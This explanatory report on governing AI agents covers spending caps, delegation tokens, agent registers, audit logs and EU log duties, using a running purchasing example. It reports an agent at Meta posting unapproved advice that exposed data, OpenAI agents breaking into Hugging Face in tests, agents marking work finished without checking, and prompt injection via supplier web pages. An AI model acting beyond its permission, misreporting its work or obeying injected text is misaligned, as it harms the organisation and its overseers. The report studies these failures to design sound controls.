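Human approval is the most flexible control and the most expensive. If a purchasing clerk spent two minutes on each of the 4,000 monthly orders, checking them would take 133 hours a month, most of a full-time job. South and colleagues suggest letting fixed rules handle routine cases and asking a person only about rare or sensitive ones. In the example, this means holding the 52nd order until someone with authority to exceed £250,000 decides. The head of purchasing, like the agent, lacks that authority.

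A person can approve an agent's request without being at a desk. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of technical standards for agents, describes a standard called CIBA that lets a person approve a request on a different device from the one that made it. An agent working at night could send its request to a manager's phone.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a limit

A spending limit is easy to write into the agent's prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, but the prompt alone can't guarantee that the agent will follow it. An agent told "Never commit more than £250,000 a month to one supplier" will probably obey most of the time. But the model reads the prompt together with everything else it receives, including suppliers' emails and web pages, and all of that text affects what it does next. A supplier could carry out a prompt injection by adding a sentence to its page that looks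 like a new instruction. The agent may also miscount its orders or lack information about what another copy of itself has ordered.

South and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that books flights. A traveller could give the agent a credit card number and tell it to keep to a budget, but the agent could overspend if it misread its instructions. If the booking service instead held the card and enforced a spending limit, it would decline any charge over that limit.

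Prompts are still the best place for guidance that can't be written as a formal rule, such as a preference for suppliers who are easy to reach by phone. A model can also help write the formal rules. South and colleagues propose that a user describe the limits in plain English, a model translate them into a machine-readable policy, and the user correct and approve the result. In their example, the user wants to keep an agent out of the financial folders, and the model writes a rule that denies access to "financials2023". A careful reviewer would check whether the rule also needs to cover a 2024 folder. South and colleagues accept that reviewers may miss translation errors and that instructions go out of date. It is safer for the software to refuse everything that the policy does not expressly allow.

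The check should run in software that the agent does not control. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose a gateway between a company's agents and its other systems. The gateway would permit, modify or deny each action, or hold it for a person to review, usually within a tenth of a second. They have not tested this theoretical design in use, so the speed is only a target. The manufacturer can use a simpler check, because its ordering software already receives every order and only has to make two comparisons. The manufacturer still has to make sure that the agent cannot edit the cap or pay suppliers another way.

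Executives seem to want this kind of control. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance, and 80 per cent rated automatic blocking of agents that break policy as critical or highly critical. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and their survey doesn't show whether automatic blocking works.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

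Some agents hand parts of their work to other agents. An agent should never be able to pass on more authority than it has, because it could then escape any limit by creating a helper without one. For example, the purchasing agent, whose own limit is £5,000, might start a sub-agent to buy packaging and let it place orders of up to £1,000, but it should not be able to let the sub-agent place orders of £10,000.

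The usual login technology was not designed for such chains. Many services rely on OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to read your calendar. After the user agrees, the app receives a token, a piece of data that it presents as proof of permission. *AI Identity* points out that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one step of delegation, from one program to one service. Companies that use it unchanged tend either to let the agent reuse the user's own token or to give it a permanent key with broad access.

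*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes an "on behalf of" arrangement that avoids the need for an agent to borrow a user's credentials. The token separately identifies the user who delegated the authority and the agent that may use it. The purchasing system would then show that the agent placed an order for the head of purchasing.

South and colleagues build on this with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, and another identifies the agent and may describe its abilities and limitations. The third, a new delegation token, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. The user signs this token digitally, with a code that only their secret key can produce. If anyone later changes £5,000 to £50,000 in the token, the signature no longer matches and the service can refuse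 the order.

For longer chains, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, would require a service to check every link. No agent could pass on more permission than it held, and a company could also limit the chain's length. The packaging sub-agent would show the ordering system both the head of purchasing's grant to the purchasing agent and the purchasing agent's narrower grant to the sub-agent. If the second grant were instead broader than the first, the system would reject the order.

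Under these designs, a signature proves who granted a permission, but not that the person had the right to grant it. If the manufacturer's head of purchasing signs a token that allows payments of £500,000 a month to one supplier, without the authority to approve that amount, the signature is still genuine. The system that issues tokens therefore has to check each one against the powers the board has delegated.

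The other problem is that separate caps add up. Suppose the purchasing agent starts five sub-agents and gives each its own monthly cap of £250,000 for the same supplier. None has more authority than the purchasing agent, so every link passes the check, yet together they could commit £1.25 million a month. A figure written into one token can't reflect what the holders of other tokens have spent. The sub-agents must either share one running total or divide the original £250,000 among them.

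South and colleagues also consider agents that pass work to each other in ordinary language. For example, a project management agent asks an accounting agent for figures and describes the limits on the request. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation of those limits, such as read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and either the user or the first agent approves it. The user's approval is a real check, but if the first agent approves, one AI model is confirming another's interpretation, and both may have made the same mistake.

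A company can use these methods internally now, because it controls both the agents and the systems they use. The methods are less mature between companies. According to *AI Identity*, no widely deployed token format in April 2026 could carry a chain of delegation that a recipient could verify cryptographically.

### How limits stop working

A company can set sensible limits on access and still lose them, commonly because agents inherit the access rights of whoever created them. Elsayed and Jones report from interviews with ten practitioners that agents in large organisations usually run this way. A practitioner in healthcare described how an employee who is allowed to see patients' health records can create an agent and share it with a colleague who is not allowed to see them. The colleague can then get the records by asking the agent. A review of user accounts would not reveal the problem,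 because the colleague's own permissions have not changed. To prevent this, the software would have to check each request against the rights of both the agent and the person asking.

Permissions also grow after approval. Suppose senior management approves the purchasing agent to buy only from a fixed list of suppliers. Later, the agent keeps failing on a misspelled address, so a technician lets it edit supplier records. The fix is reasonable, but the agent can now add suppliers to the list, so the restriction no longer works, even though it is still in the document that senior management approved. A permission can also widen without anyone editing it, for instance when a colleague moves the payroll files into a folder that the agent can already read.

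Expiry dates help because somebody has to renew the permission and may look at it then. Structured permissions also help because a company can store each version and compare them. Neither will do much if the person renewing the permission compares it only with last month's version, not with the one that senior management approved.

A person who receives too many approval requests may start granting them without a proper review, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. They give no figures for how often this happens, but it is easy to imagine in the purchasing example. Spread over 20 working days, the 4,000 orders come to 200 a day, nearly all of them fine, so an approver could easily get into the habit of clicking "yes" without checking.

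Even an attentive approver may miss the split orders, because the 52nd looks exactly like the first. The approval screen has to show the running total beside each order's £4,900, and preferably also who may approve anything above £250,000.

### The forum post at Meta

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta used one of the company's own AI agents to analyse a technical question that an employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent did so, then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The incident involved no money and no outside attacker. Jyoti Mann reported it in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026), using internal communications and an incident report, and Meta confirmed that the incident happened.

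Another employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorised employees could access systems containing sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A spokesperson said nobody had mishandled user data, and the company found no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

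Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi blame the agent too much when they write that the AI itself was the failure in this case. The agent posted a message, but the exposure followed only when an employee acted on it. The post was labelled as written by an AI, so the employee had some warning.

Restricting the agent's access to data would not have prevented this, since the harm came through what it wrote. Requiring the engineer to approve every post would have provided a chance to stop this one, although an engineer who trusted the analysis might have approved it anyway. A limit in the system that held the data would probably have been more dependable. Meta could have required a second person to confirm any change that gave more staff access to sensitive records. Such a rule works equally well against bad advice from a human colleague.

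## Keeping a register of every AI unit

An organisation can only set limits for agents it knows about. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer sets up a second agent to negotiate prices with suppliers by email. It places no orders, so the caps in the ordering software do not apply to it. Nobody has decided what it may promise, and nobody reads what it sends. If a supplier later insists on one of its promises, senior management won't know whom to ask.

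A register lists an organisation's AI units, with the owner and the authority of each. Keeping it complete is hard. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had 126 active uses of AI on its internal list in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Much of the growth was new work, but 43 of the uses had begun before August 2022 and were added to the internal list only in 2023 or later. In November 2022 the IRS also began work on a system to identify possible insider threats among its computer users, but it did not add the system to the list until June 2025, so an official who relied on the list would not have known about the system before then.

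### What an entry contains

An entry should tell a stranger what the agent is for, who answers for it, and whether its present settings match what somebody approved. The purchasing agent's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | PUR-014, with its own login to the ordering system | Links each order to this agent |
| Owner | R. Hughes, head of purchasing. Deputy: S. Brandt | Gives people someone to ask, and a successor |
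| Purpose | Buys parts and materials for the factory, but not services or machinery | Helps a reviewer notice work that nobody gave it |
| Permissions | Orders up to £5,000, and £250,000 a month per supplier including sub-agents. Reads stock levels and emails approved suppliers. Cannot edit supplier records | Can be compared with the settings in the software |
| Sub-agents | Up to five at a time, for packaging only, with orders up to £1,000 | Covers helpers too short-lived to list |
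| Model version | Vendor's model 4.2, with instructions dated 2 March 2026 | Shows whether earlier tests still apply |
| Start date | 2 March 2026 | Shows which orders could be the agent's |
| Review date | Last review 1 September 2026, next 1 December 2026 | Shows how old the information is |
| End date | 1 March 2027 | The login expires unless somebody renews it |

The owner field needs a person's name. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for an identifiable owner who is "not a committee, function, or title". An entry that says only "head of purchasing" still looks correct when the post is vacant. They also want a trail that can't be erased by replacing the named person, so the register should keep the names of former owners and the dates they were responsible.

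The model version listed in the register can become wrong even if nobody at the manufacturer changes the agent, because the vendor may update the model without telling its customers. Gulf News' *As AI agents evolve, outdated risk assessments could give corporate boards false assurance* gives the example of an agent that reviews purchasing requests and recommends exceptions for a person to approve. If the company later lets the agent approve some exceptions itself, the original test results are still accurate for the agent as it was tested, but they don't cover its new authority.

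Organisations also have to decide what counts as one AI unit. The IRS used a single entry for a tool that selected tax returns for research audits, although two other business units had since adopted it to choose returns for audits of suspected non-compliance. The IRS thought one entry was enough because the goals were similar. GAO wanted separate entries because the tool affected different taxpayers in each business unit and might carry different risks. GAO's approach is better for accountability, because the person who answers for a research tool can't answer for how another department uses it. If the manufacturer's warehouse copies the purchasing agent, the copy needs its own entry and its own owner.

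### Separate identities and departing owners

Security specialists call a login that belongs to no human user a non-human identity. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, put the number of these identities in companies at more than 80 for every human one. Their count includes ordinary programs and devices, so an AI agent is easy to overlook.

Giving an agent its own login makes it easier to stop as well as trace. If the purchasing agent shares a key with the stock-counting program and the invoice scanner, cancelling the key stops all three, so whoever has to decide may hesitate. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend SPIFFE, a standard that gives a running program its own cryptographic identity instead of one tied to a person. The ordering system can then check which program is calling it, but the register still has to show who is responsible for that program.

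Many organisations seem not to keep such a register yet. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 68 per cent of organisations surveyed could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's. Strata, which commissioned a separate survey of 285 IT and security professionals, reports that teams still share people's credentials with agents. Strata and Aembit, which sponsored the first survey, both sell access-management products.

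When an agent's owner leaves, the effect depends on whose login the agent uses. If the purchasing agent runs on Hughes's account, the IT department closes the account on Hughes's last day and the ordering stops, perhaps in the middle of a production run. IT may leave the account open to avoid that, but the agent then places orders under a former employee's login. An agent with its own account keeps running without an owner.

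The manufacturer can prevent this by connecting the register to its personnel records. When Hughes resigns, the software lists every agent Hughes owns and prompts for a new owner, who has to accept the job. If nobody has accepted by Hughes's last day, the deputy takes over. An agent with no deputy can no longer place orders but keeps its records, so that a successor can see what it had in progress.

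Few companies have a formal procedure for retiring AI agents. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and 21 per cent said their company had one. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

Staff departures can damage the register too. The US Small Business Administration published no AI inventories from 2021 to 2024, despite federal requirements, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, published in March 2026, listed seven uses. Officials told GAO that they could not determine why the agency had not published the earlier ones, because documentation was missing and the responsible staff had changed.

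### Finding agents that nobody listed

The cheapest method is to ask staff, but they can declare only what they know about and recognise as AI. The IRS sent requests to the whole agency in October 2024 and August 2025, and its policy required all AI to be on the internal list. Even so, GAO found that the list omitted tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The officials responsible for missing entries knew about the process but did not realise it covered AI supplied by contractors. Officials also said they had not known that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI at all.

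The login system lists active accounts and keys, and invoices show which departments pay for AI models, so neither record depends on anyone's memory. These records miss agents that use a person's login, free tools, and AI that a supplier includes in a larger service. Searching contracts can help find AI in supplier services, although IRS procurement officials warned that contracts often describe the result the agency wants rather than the technology. An official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible, but the agency had not yet examined thousands of contract documents.

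Companies can monitor their networks for traffic from AI agents. The untested design by Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi includes software that would recognise AI systems by their pattern of requests and response times and automatically add each new one to an inventory. The software would miss an agent that runs entirely in a vendor's cloud, since that traffic may never cross the company's network. It could record when an agent was active and which user was involved, but somebody would still have to find out what the agent was for.

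Vendors' administration tools let administrators see and block agents, but only on the vendor's own platform. These tools are the natural place to look for agents that nobody in the company asked for. Bill Lewis, a company chair, writes in Board Agenda that Microsoft supplies some agents by default in its office software. Google's Gemini Enterprise lets an agent's owner share it with colleagues without an administrator's approval, unless an administrator has changed that setting. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, unlisted agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51 per cent), which a vendor's tools may well not cover.

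The methods work best together. Suppose staff at the manufacturer declare 40 agents, the login system shows 35 agent accounts, and 28 agents appear in both lists. Seven accounts belong to agents that nobody declared. Twelve declared agents have no account, so they either have stopped running or are using somebody else's login, and the manufacturer needs to check which.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many agents both methods missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. If the two lists were independent, the total would be about

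40 × 35 / 28 = 50.

The lists contain 47 different agents between them, so about three would still be missing. The true number is probably higher because the lists are not independent. An employee who hides an agent from a staff survey is also likely to run it on a personal account.

### Official audits and vendors' surveys

The most reliable figures come from US federal agencies, because the law requires them to keep inventories and GAO has examined the entries. GAO reviewed 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found that five gave comprehensive information about every use of AI they listed, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. Two agencies had listed things that were not AI. These findings cover public bodies in one country and all kinds of AI, not just agents, so companies may do better or worse.

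Most figures for companies come from surveys sponsored by firms that sell a remedy. The Gulf News article, whose writers had commissioned the research, reports that 34 per cent of more than 800 managers in compliance, risk and IT said their organisation kept a formal inventory of AI models. The sample resembles that of a March 2026 survey by Optro (2026), which sells governance software, although Optro's announcement does not include the 34 per cent figure. An inventory of models also differs from a register of agents, since a company could list one model correctly and have 200 unlisted agents running on it.

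In a survey announced by the Cloud Security Alliance, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered previously unknown AI agents in the past year. The Alliance wrote in its headline that 82 per cent "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but some may have listed or removed those agents since, and an organisation that never looked would have discovered none. A department may also have approved an agent without telling the security staff who answered the survey, so an unknown agent is not necessarily an unapproved one.

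The same survey found that 68 per cent of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of respondents were highly confident and had recently found an agent they had not known about. Finding it may have made some of them confident, but the result is still a good reason to treat an organisation's own assurances with caution.

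*The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* (Vineet, 2025) found that only 17 per cent of organisations "continuously monitor agent-to-agent interactions". The survey had a little over 100 respondents, so the figure represents fewer than about 20 organisations, and Vineet works for Akto, which sells agent monitoring. Only 69 per cent of the organisations were piloting or running agents, so the share of those that monitored them could be as high as a quarter. Salt Security's *The Era of Agentic Security Is Here* (2026) surveyed more than 300 security leaders about machine traffic in general and classed 48.9 per cent of organisations as essentially blind to it, which would leave about half with at least some view.

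Such figures also change as people repeat them. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi attribute the 17 per cent to a survey by EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, and change the 82 per cent into the share of organisations confident about governing their agents. The surveys reasonably suggest that incomplete registers are common, but none of the percentages is reliable enough to quote as a measurement.

### How registers go wrong

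A register can become inaccurate within a month of being compiled. IRS policy requires staff to check entries at least once a year and whenever something important changes, yet GAO found problems in 62 entries. Nearly 10 per cent of the listed uses lacked a status or a stage of development, so a reader could not tell whether the AI was running. The IRS began reviewing the quality of each entry in 2024 but suspended the reviews in early 2025 after losing staff.

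A register that relies on people to update it will probably become outdated whenever the organisation cuts costs. Connecting it to the login system is safer. The system then issues logins only to agents with a register entry, ends each login on the entry's end date, and updates the entry when an agent's permissions change. People only have to maintain the details that software can't fill in, mainly the agent's purpose and owner.

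Expiry dates also remove agents that nobody uses. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it could see more than 500,000 agents across the company, and that they produced over 65,000 responses a day for employees, as Lewis recounts in Board Agenda. At that rate, the average agent answered an employee about once every eight days. Some agents do work that doesn't involve answering employees, but many were probably idle, and an idle agent may still have access to company data.

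A weekly scan will almost never catch a temporary sub-agent, which may exist for only a few seconds. If the purchasing agent started one for each order, a complete register would grow by 4,000 entries a month. The purchasing agent's entry should instead describe the kinds of sub-agent it may start, as in the table above. Software can then give each sub-agent a temporary identity that includes the parent's, much as a delegation token does, and the parent's owner is accountable for all of them.

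Organisations often exempt research and test systems. Of the 126 uses on the IRS list, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, but the agency still had to list them internally. GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt from the federal inventory requirement. Keeping some systems out of a published list is defensible, but leaving them off the internal one is much harder to justify after 2026, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in tests. A laboratory should register every test environment in which a model can use tools, with an owner who can stop it, but need not register every run.

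### Whether registration drives use underground

Employees who expect a long form followed by a refusal may not disclose their agents. Gomez (2026), in *Shadow AI, Rogue Agents, and Data Leaks*, a report for the security company Akamai, finds that nearly half of workplace AI conversations use personal accounts. The figure does not show that registers caused this hidden use, since people also use personal accounts out of habit or because their employer offers nothing better.

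Officials in the IRS's criminal investigation unit told GAO that they might have left tools off the main inventory because including them would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested giving sensitive tools a brief entry in that inventory and keeping a separate, more detailed list of them.

The objection applies more to slow approval than to registration itself. The manufacturer could ask for only a name, an owner and a purpose, and issue a read-only login the same day. It would require the full entry before an agent could spend money, write to outsiders or change records. IRS officials also preferred a partial entry to none, but they lacked the staff to complete the entries later. A short entry should therefore come with a login that expires after, say, 30 days.

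Registration can also prevent duplicated work. Two IRS units each built AI to analyse the same tax form, and officials responsible for one of the tools said they might have avoided the effort if they had known about the other sooner. Some employees will still prefer not to register their agents, but without a company login, those agents can't place orders in the company's system unless the employees share their own passwords.

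## Recording enough to reconstruct an action

Anyone at the manufacturer can use the register to find out who owns the purchasing agent and what it is allowed to do, but not what it did last Monday morning. That requires an audit trail, the stored record of what the agent did, in what order, with what permission and with what result. Most software keeps a log, but programmers usually design logs to help them find faults. A log that is good enough for restarting a failed program may be useless to someone deciding whether an order was allowed.

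*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a log must contain for that second purpose. In the paper, the goal is accountability, which means that someone can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it didn't. Auditing is the process of determining this, and a system is auditable if it has kept enough trustworthy evidence to make auditing possible. The paper claims that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. Bovens's definition of accountability also requires that somebody may face consequences, so a good log is necessary but far from sufficient for accountability in his sense.

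### The five parts of a verdict

The framework starts from the end of an audit and works backwards. Suppose an agent reads customer records and emails a client, who complains the next day that the email disclosed something it should not have. Nian and colleagues write the auditor's finding as

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*).

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is the context in which it happened, and *ν* is the verdict under a stated rule, either "comply" or "violate". The symbol *r* stands for the responsible component, or the chain of responsibility from it back to a person, and *σ* stands for the record's protection against later changes. The log has to meet a separate condition for each part.

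| Condition | What the auditor has to establish | Main measures | What the purchasing agent's log needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of the necessary details kept for each | Supplier, goods, price and time of every order, and the text of every promise |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context | Share of the phases of work in the log; total length of the missing phases | Refused orders, retries and approvals |
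| Policy checkability | Whether the action followed the rules | Share of rules that the log can decide; time from breach to finding | Every field that the company's rules refer to |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | Share of actions with a complete chain; average length of the chain | The sub-agent, the purchasing agent and its owner |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | Strength of protection, on a four-level scale; time needed to verify the record | Protection against later editing |

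In an invented example of the measures, the purchasing agent places its 4,000 orders in one month and also sends 300 emails that promise something to a supplier. The log contains all the orders and none of the emails, so the action coverage rate is 4,000 / 4,300, or 93 per cent. The log is missing every promise the agent made outside the ordering system, even though the rate seems high.

Coverage also does not measure the quality of each entry. If an agent places 4,000 orders and the log records only that it used the ordering system each time, every order is covered, but an auditor could not reconstruct any of them. The framework therefore has a second measure, record fidelity. If an auditor needs eight details to reconstruct an order and the log keeps six, fidelity is 75 per cent.

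A full record of an action can still mislead without its context. In the email example, a policy check might have blocked the agent's first draft before the agent reworded it and a person approved the new version. An auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the first draft passed the check or the agent got around it. Lifecycle phase coverage is the share of an action's phases, such as attempt, block, retry and approval, that appear in the log. A log that covers nine phases out of ten may be missing one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also add up the length of the gaps, which they call gap burden.

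These measures are easier to define than to calculate. A phase missing from the log may have gone unrecorded or may never have happened, and Nian and colleagues treat telling these cases apart as an open problem. They suggest that the software might have to mark the start and end of each phase. Action coverage is also hard to calculate because it requires a separate way to count the actions missing from the log. The manufacturer would have to get its figure of 300 emails from the mail server.

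Responsibility attribution requires tracing a packaging order from the sub-agent to the purchasing agent and then to its owner, R. Hughes. Suppose sub-agents place 500 of the 4,000 orders, and for those orders the log identifies only the sub-agents, which stopped existing seconds later. The complete chain is then available for 3,500 of the 4,300 actions, or 81 per cent. The delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose would help by showing who had permission to act, but Nian and colleagues point out that tracing who actually caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

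Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, because an agent that could edit its own log unnoticed could make the rest of the record look perfect. The framework's scale for integrity runs from unprotected records to records with digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

A system counts as auditable when it reaches a minimum on each of the main measures. Each organisation has to choose its own minimums, and Nian and colleagues offer no evidence on where to set them. They are right that the choice depends on the risk, but a single percentage is a poor way to express it. Coverage of 93 per cent might be fine if the missing actions were stock queries, but clearly not if they were commitments to suppliers.

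### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Suppose the manufacturer has a rule that orders to new suppliers need prior approval, where a new supplier is one from which the company has never bought before. The log contains this entry:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Order | 88213 |
| Sent | 14 September 2026, 10:42 |
| Placed by | PUR-014, on behalf of R. Hughes |
| Supplier | Norwick Fasteners, no earlier orders |
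| Goods and price | 9,000 bolts, £3,150 |
| Approval | S. Brandt, 14 September 2026, 10:15 |
| Result | Supplier confirmed at 10:44 |

To apply the rule, an auditor needs to know whether the supplier was new, when the agent sent the order, and whether anyone had approved it by then. Norwick Fasteners was a new supplier, and Brandt approved the order 27 minutes before the agent sent it, so the order complies. If Brandt had approved it at 11:05, after the agent had sent it, the same fields would show a breach.

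If the log entries had no approval row, the auditor could not tell whether the 10:42 order to a new supplier complied with the rule or breached it. Nothing would show that anyone approved the order, but Brandt might well have approved it on a screen whose results nobody stored.

| Approval in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Brandt, 10:15 | Complies |
| Brandt, 11:05 | Breach |
| Field present, with the value "none" | Breach |
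| No such field | Undecidable |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. If the software always fills in the approval field, "none" is evidence that nobody approved the order, but a log without the field contains no evidence either way.

Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition. Let *π* be a rule and *F* the set of fields needed to decide it. Let *S* be all the steps in the agent's work that could supply those fields, including any approval step. If even one field in *F* is missing from the log's record of every step in *S*, then

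*π*(*L*) = ⊥,

where *L* is the log and ⊥ means undecidable. The proof is short. By definition, a rule is decidable only when the entries taken together contain every field it needs. If one field is absent from all of them, the entries taken together lack it too, so neither verdict is available.

They concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost immediately from their definition, which is a little strict. Suppose 150 of the month's 4,000 orders went to new suppliers. The other 3,850 comply whether or not anyone approved them, so the missing approval field doesn't matter for those. But the proposition holds in full for the 150 orders the rule was written to catch. Another ten years of entries without that field would only add more orders that nobody can check for compliance.

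Omitting a single field can also make several rules impossible to check. If the manufacturer has ten rules and three of them refer to approvals, dropping the approval field reduces the share of rules that can be checked from the log from 100 per cent to 70 per cent. Senior management may not notice, because an auditor who looks for breaches of those three rules will find none. A report of "no breaches found" would be true but misleading. The auditor should report the three totals separately: 3,850 orders complied, none was found in breach, and 150 were undecidable.

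The manufacturer can add the field, but only for future orders. For past orders, an auditor might find Brandt's approvals in an email folder and match them to the order numbers, but cannot recover any that Brandt gave in person.

All of this applies to what Nian and colleagues call structural rules, which software can check from recorded fields. A rule that the agent must not mislead suppliers is outside the framework, because somebody has to read the emails and judge them. A verdict of "comply" also covers only the rules that exist. The £240,000 of orders to the supplier with the lapsed safety certificate would pass, because the manufacturer had no rule about certificates. A log showing where the agent got the certificate would at least help explain the mistake.

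### The evidence for the framework

Nian and colleagues support their argument with three studies, on whether current agent software is ready for auditing, whether the overhead of recording is acceptable, and what an auditor can still do when logs are missing.

For the first, they used Agent Audit, a program that searches source code for security weaknesses without running it. It reported 617 weaknesses in six prominent open-source agent projects and classed 269 of them as critical. About 64 per cent involved tools that don't check what the AI model sends them. Nian and colleagues reason that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible but indirect, since a program can carry out a dangerous command and log it accurately. They describe the figures as measurements of security, not of auditability.

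The raw total from such a tool is also a weak guide to how many real problems there are. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting dismissed 615 of them as probable false alarms, though the researchers attribute most of those to OpenClaw's deliberate policy of trusting its extensions.

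The second study is more directly useful. It tests Aegis, a working gateway similar to the one Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi propose. Aegis checks each request before the tool runs and writes a signed record. In tests it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless requests. Over 1,000 requests, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of requests were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Nobody would notice the delay, because an AI model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

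At the median delay, checking and recording the purchasing agent's 4,000 orders would add about 33 seconds a month. The false alarms would take more time. If the rate were the same, the program would flag 48 legitimate orders a month, and a person would have to review each one. Aegis also reliably records only the component that made the request, not the full chain behind it, so the records of the packaging orders would still not link them to Hughes.

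For cases where logs are missing, the researchers tested a method that gives each agent a slightly different statistical pattern in its choice of words. Someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which passage, even if the document no longer names its authors. With groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the text correctly. In a harder test, which removed all agent identifiers, it scored 21.5 to 24.5 per cent, while the methods they compared it with scored at most 4.2 per cent. Picking an agent at random would be right 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The other methods scored far below that, which suggests that the test used a stricter measure, but the new method's scores are still too low to support a finding against anybody.

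The word-pattern method has to be in place before the agents start writing. It can't show whether an order followed a rule or restore an approval that nobody stored. The researchers did not test it against somebody trying to defeat it.

The same group built all three tools, and nobody has yet completely audited a working system under this framework, as Nian and colleagues acknowledge. They also examined only open-source software, so companies' private systems may be better or worse. The case for the five conditions therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what a verdict requires, which is persuasive without the experiments. The Aegis results also give good reason to think that recording an agent's actions as they happen adds little overhead.

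### When an agent reports that its work is finished

The result field in the purchase order comes from the supplier's confirmation. If the agent filled it in, the entry would contain only the agent's claim, and agents often make such claims without checking them. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured this in 45 sessions of real programming work that one developer at Intel did with an AI agent between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one request by the developer to the next. The agent changed code in 893 episodes, and about one in four of those ended without any check after its last change.

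Khan and K S got this figure from a set of rules that sorted the agent's actions into checks and other work. Checks included running the changed program, opening the changed web page and running a formal test. An early version of the rules missed many informal checks and put the unverified share at 42.1 per cent. The final version put it at 25.1 per cent. Khan then inspected by hand 30 episodes that the rules had classed as unverified and 30 classed as verified, and agreed with the rules on 25 and 29 of them respectively. Correcting for those errors gives an unverified share of 23.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17.1 to 35.7.

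The agent's own to-do lists were less reliable. It marked 322 items as completed after editing files for them, and for 186 of these (57.8 per cent) it had run no check between the edit and the claim. A progress display based on those lists would have shown a manager all 322 as finished.

One developer and one product are a narrow basis for a general rate. The developer may also have tested some of the code by hand, which the logs would not show, so the true share of unchecked work could be lower. But the rules counted a check even if it failed. Khan and K S cite AgentLens, a study of a different agent on standard test problems, which found missing checks, blind retries or repeated breakages in 10.7 per cent of successful runs. Unchecked work is evidently not limited to this developer, though its frequency probably varies widely.

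A log needs to distinguish what an agent requested from what happened. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 failed or never finished, so a log that recorded each edit when the agent requested it would include 40 changes that never happened. The purchasing agent's log likewise needs separate entries for sending an order and for the supplier's acceptance.

Khan and K S also found 24 pairs of sessions in which the later one used a file that the earlier one had changed. A search for sessions that started within ten minutes of another session ending would have found only six of these pairs, because the typical gap between writing a file and using it was 8.8 days. Anyone tracing responsibility across sessions therefore needs a record of which files each session read and wrote.

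### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most explicit duties to keep such records, but they do not apply yet. They cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use.

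Article 12 defines the logs by these purposes and mostly doesn't specify which fields they must contain. It gives a minimum list only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The last item is close to the approval field in the purchase order. A company using any other kind of high-risk system could keep extensive logs but leave out approvals, and discover only during a dispute that it cannot tell from them whether its most important rule was followed.

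Providers, the companies that supply a system, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. In both cases the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on data protection, may change it. Six months is short for an audit. If the manufacturer kept its logs for exactly that long, it would delete the entry for order 88213 in mid-March 2027, before an auditor reviewed the year's accounts in April.

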